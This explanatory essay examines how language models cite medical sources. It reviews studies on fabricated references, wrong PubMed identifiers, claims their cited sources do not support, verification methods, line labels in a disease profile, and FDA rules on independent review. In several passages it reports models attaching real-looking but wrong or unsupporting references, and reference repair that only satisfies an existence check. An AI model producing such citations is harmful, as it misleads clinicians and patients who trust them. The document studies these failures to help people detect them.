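A model that writes from intrinsic knowledge has no document to cite. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that it often gives no references unless the user asks. The first MITRE profile had none. If the user asks, the model has to assemble each reference from its weights. It can easily produce plausible parts, such as a surname common in thyroid research, a journal that publishes on hormones and a recent year. But the parts belong to one real paper only if the model has learned that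 exact combination, which is more likely for a famous review than for a small study of relapse rates.

Early chatbots were very unreliable at citing sources. When Whiles and colleagues asked ChatGPT for sources in a 2023 study, 92.3% of its answers had some kind of citation problem. Ekenci and Altan (2026) cite that figure in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* as background to their test of newer models. *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* counted invented references separately and found 383 among 3,250, or 12%.

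Current rates of invented references depend heavily on the system. Ekenci and Altan asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026 and found no invented references either time. But Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, compared six AI systems that write medical research papers and found that 2.9% to 36.8% of references were hallucinated. The rate may also depend on the topic. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models without retrieval on ten topics in neurocritical care and found signs that the rate varied between them, though ten topics are too few to confirm it.

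Invented references have also entered the literature that people use as a curated source. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a steep rise in 2024, which the researchers link partly to language models and possibly to paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers. The fake references had correct formatting, real researchers' names and plausible dates. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, the fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. A model could therefore quote a review accurately and cite it correctly even though the source the review cites for the claim does not exist.

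### Real papers under the wrong number

With web search on, recent models rarely invent papers but often attach the wrong identifier to a reference. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports on a medRxiv preprint in which Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology review articles and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

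Of these errors, 0.6% (at most about 15 references) were pure fabrications, and 77% were references with a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a wrong digit usually leads to a real paper on another subject. A reader who only checks that the link works would not notice the error.

When a citation has a wrong number, its title and authors may still identify a paper that states the claim, and a reader could find that paper by searching for the title. The figures therefore don't show how many claims lacked evidence, although Yesil Science describes the errors as real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

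The difference in error rate between heavily and lightly researched topics fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), so this study doesn't establish whether the amount of research matters. Yesil Science nevertheless takes the result to mean that popular topics are just as prone to errors.

Shin and colleagues also tested chain-of-verification, an automatic check in which a language model turns a draft into factual questions, answers each one separately and uses the answers to find errors. Experts had judged 62 of 270 references problematic. The check found 60 of the 62, including every fabrication and every wrong number, for a sensitivity of 96.8%. Its specificity was 98.6%, which implies three false alarms among the 208 sound references.

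The share of warnings that are correct depends on how common problems are. In this sample, 60 of 63 warnings (95%) were correct. If GPT-5.5 wrote 1,000 references with its usual error rate, the check would find about 111 of the 115 problems and raise about 13 false alarms, so about 90% of its warnings would be correct. That is accurate enough to decide which references a person should examine first. But the experts' set came from cardiology, and the check might do worse in a specialty with less consistent indexing or terminology.

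### Whether the source states the claim

The largest test of support is SourceCheckup, a program described by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by four of the researchers, explains how an earlier version worked:

1. The program generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
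2. The model under test answers each question and gives its sources.
3. The program splits the answer into individual statements and pairs each statement with the answer's sources.
4. GPT-4 judges whether the source supports the statement.

Doctors reviewed hundreds of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another, so it was a reasonable judge for this task. The scoring counted a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supported it, so a reader who opened only the reference next to a sentence could have found less support than the scores suggest.

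The published version covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no supporting source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Across the seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with search did better than the four other models, whose problems mostly began with links that did not work. Sources fully supported only about 10% of the answers by Gemini Pro, the weakest of them. Search therefore fixed the dead links, but many statements still lacked support.

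If 30% of the 45 requirements in the second MITRE profile cited references that did not support them, that would be 13 or 14 requirements. These could still be true, but an editor would have to find another source for each one.

GPT-4 with search sometimes cited sources that did not support its claims. It recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction, but its source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and need less energy. It also said that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but its source concluded that they do not.

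GPT-4 with search fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit, but did better on those based on Mayo Clinic and UpToDate. Stanford HAI concludes that the models do worst for the patients who might need the information most.

Newer models seem to do better, although the studies count different things. In August 2026, Ekenci and Altan found that 86.4% of ChatGPT's sources fully supported the claims attached to them, 11.0% supported them partly and 2.6% did not support them. They counted sources, while SourceCheckup counted statements. An answer with ten statements and two references, each supporting a different statement, would score 100% by Ekenci and Altan's method and 20% by SourceCheckup's.

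The reputation of a source is also a poor substitute for reading it. Between the two rounds of Ekenci and Altan's test, the share of high-quality sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed papers, rose from 77.4% to 96.9%. The share of sources that fully supported the claims they were cited for rose only from 80.1% to 86.4%, and this change was not statistically significant. One of the unsupported claims compared radiotherapy with surveillance (monitoring the patient without further treatment), but the study cited for it compared two doses of radiotherapy.

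Bad references were not a reliable sign of a bad answer either. Six of the 2026 answers contained an unsupported source, and the reviewers had rated five of those six fully accurate. Of the four answers they rated misleading, three had no unsupported source. At least in this small sample, checking the references cannot replace checking the content.

### Sources added after the claim

Ekenci and Altan asked ChatGPT for references only after it had answered, so the references may not have influenced the answer, though most supported it. In the *SafeLLM* experiments, drafting from memory and then searching for supporting sentences helped models find the right part of a long guideline. Adding sources afterwards can work well if someone compares each source with the claim and changes the claim where they differ.

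Checking that references exist, without comparing them with the claims they support, can make a text look better without making it more reliable. Shi and colleagues added a step that verified and repaired the references of their best-performing system, which raised its citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. A review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, objects that nobody checked whether the replacement references were relevant to the claims, and that they only had to exist in a database. A program could meet that requirement by attaching any real thyroid paper to any sentence about the thyroid.

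### What line labels let a reviewer check

The MITRE prompt asked for line labels, which are much more precise than a list of papers. A label such as "1.52" would mean line 52 of document 1, and several points in the profile could share a line.

These labels make the first two tests almost automatic. A program can reject a label that is not in the supplied text, and each label belongs to only one document. To check support, a reviewer reads one line instead of a whole chapter. To check context, they read the lines around it, which might include the country or the type of patient.

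Labels can also help a reviewer find omissions, because the reviewer can list the source lines that no point in the profile cites and check them for anything important. If no requirement had cited StatPearls' line on the first blood tests, the missing TSH test would have been easier to spot. An ordinary reference to "StatPearls" cannot show that a line was left uncited, because the profile might cite the chapter for something else.

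A label doesn't prove where a figure came from. The model could write 45% from memory and attach the label of the nearest line about remission. One could test this by changing the figure in the supplied text and running the prompt again, much as *ClashEval* altered its documents. If StatPearls' American rate were changed to 33–43% and the profile still gave 45%, the 45% probably came from elsewhere.

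Calculated figures need a different kind of record. The 1.35% risk of Graves' disease for women under 60 appears in no source, because the team derived it from several assumptions. A useful record would give the formula and the source of each assumption. A reviewer would then have seen either that the 3% lifetime risk had no source or that its source described only Graves' disease.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a retrieval system that checks an answer one claim at a time, traces each claim to the source text and corrects it if necessary. This could catch errors in a finished text that has no labels, but the passage that supports a claim may not be where the claim came from.

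### How editing breaks the labels

Labels are easy to lose during editing. An editor who merges two points may keep only one label. A new sentence based on clinical experience has no line to cite, and someone preparing a clean copy may delete all the labels as clutter. Kramer and colleagues do not explain why their printed profile has no labels.

A citation label that no longer matches the text can be worse than no label. For example, if the model correctly writes "20–30%" with the label of StatPearls' sentence on the American study, and an editor changes the rate to 45% but keeps the label, the profile cites a specific sentence that contradicts its figure. Line numbers also shift when a source is updated, so the same label could point to a different sentence in next year's version.

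Software could prevent much of this by storing each label in a separate field, along with a dated copy of the source. Whenever a statement changed, the software would then mark its citation as unchecked until someone compared the two again. The MITRE team already used a similar link at the next stage, where every state in a Synthea module had to include the number of the requirement that justified it. Readers of a finished module can therefore trace a probability back to the profile, but in the printed version they can rarely trace it further.

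### Whether anyone opens the reference

Critics of citations in AI answers argue that readers trust the citations without opening them, so a wrong reference can do more harm than none. Ekenci and Altan warn that citing an authoritative source can make readers more confident in a statement the source does not support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that checking becomes an extra task once the reader has a convenient answer, and that many people lack the time, database access or expertise to do it.

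Evidence on how clinicians check a model's output is limited. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described their methods in interviews. Many relied on their own knowledge, gut feeling or further questions to the model. Some also looked at the references, and one preferred the search tool Perplexity because it shows its sources. The doctors said that checking references gave them a sense of security. But a respected name in the list does little to show whether the source supports the claim or fits the context. The interviews also do not show how often the doctors opened a source.

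Many references in scientific papers appear to go unopened. Researchers quoted by CIDRAP cite systematic reviews showing that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error, and they conclude that checking references is not a standard part of peer review. If reviewers often skip this step, a doctor between appointments is unlikely to do it for every answer a model gives.

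In the comparison run by OpenEvidence, however, physicians who saw citations rated the systems much as those who did not. This suggests that visible references do not always sway readers, although people may read more critically in an evaluation than at work.

The objection is strongest for a chatbot's answer, which one person may read once. But many people reuse the text of a disease profile. If one editor checks all 45 statements and corrects the errors, later readers benefit even if none of them opens a reference. To know whether they can rely on that work, they need a record of who checked each citation and when.

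### The US condition on independent review

US law gives developers of some medical software a reason to show their sources. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a 2016 law excludes certain software for health professionals from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that the software must meet:

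- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or similar data.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software to decide about a patient.

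A list of references alone does not meet the fourth criterion. FDA gives the example of software that ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. The software identifies its purpose, its users and the patient information it considers. But it still counts as a device because it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show other considerations such as warnings from the drugs' labels.

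A similar program for cancer drugs passes. It explains how its developers selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises each study's strength, shows which studies most closely match the patient and gives the reason for the ranking. Software for advanced kidney disease also passes. It shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria and flags any expected information that is missing. These details are mostly about context, because a doctor has to judge whether the evidence applies to the patient.

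FDA also recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that they put the most relevant information first to avoid overload. A hundred unordered references could therefore make independent review harder. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion however good its references are, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review them. FDA bases this reasoning partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which becomes stronger under time pressure.

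The FDA guidance is not legally binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. The criterion requires software to be designed so that review is possible. It does not require proof that doctors open the sources, though FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so software that gives the same recommendations to patients is a device. However, FDA does not actively enforce device requirements for every such product.

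A profile used only to generate fictional Synthea patients makes no recommendation about a real person, so the condition would not apply. The condition could apply if a developer built the same profile into a tool that suggests tests or treatments to doctors. The origin of each claim would then matter, because the law refers to the *basis* of a recommendation. If a model recommended a treatment from its own knowledge and then searched for supporting papers, a doctor could review the papers but not what led to the recommendation. The guidance does not discuss this case, but its examples refer to the studies and guidelines the software relied on.
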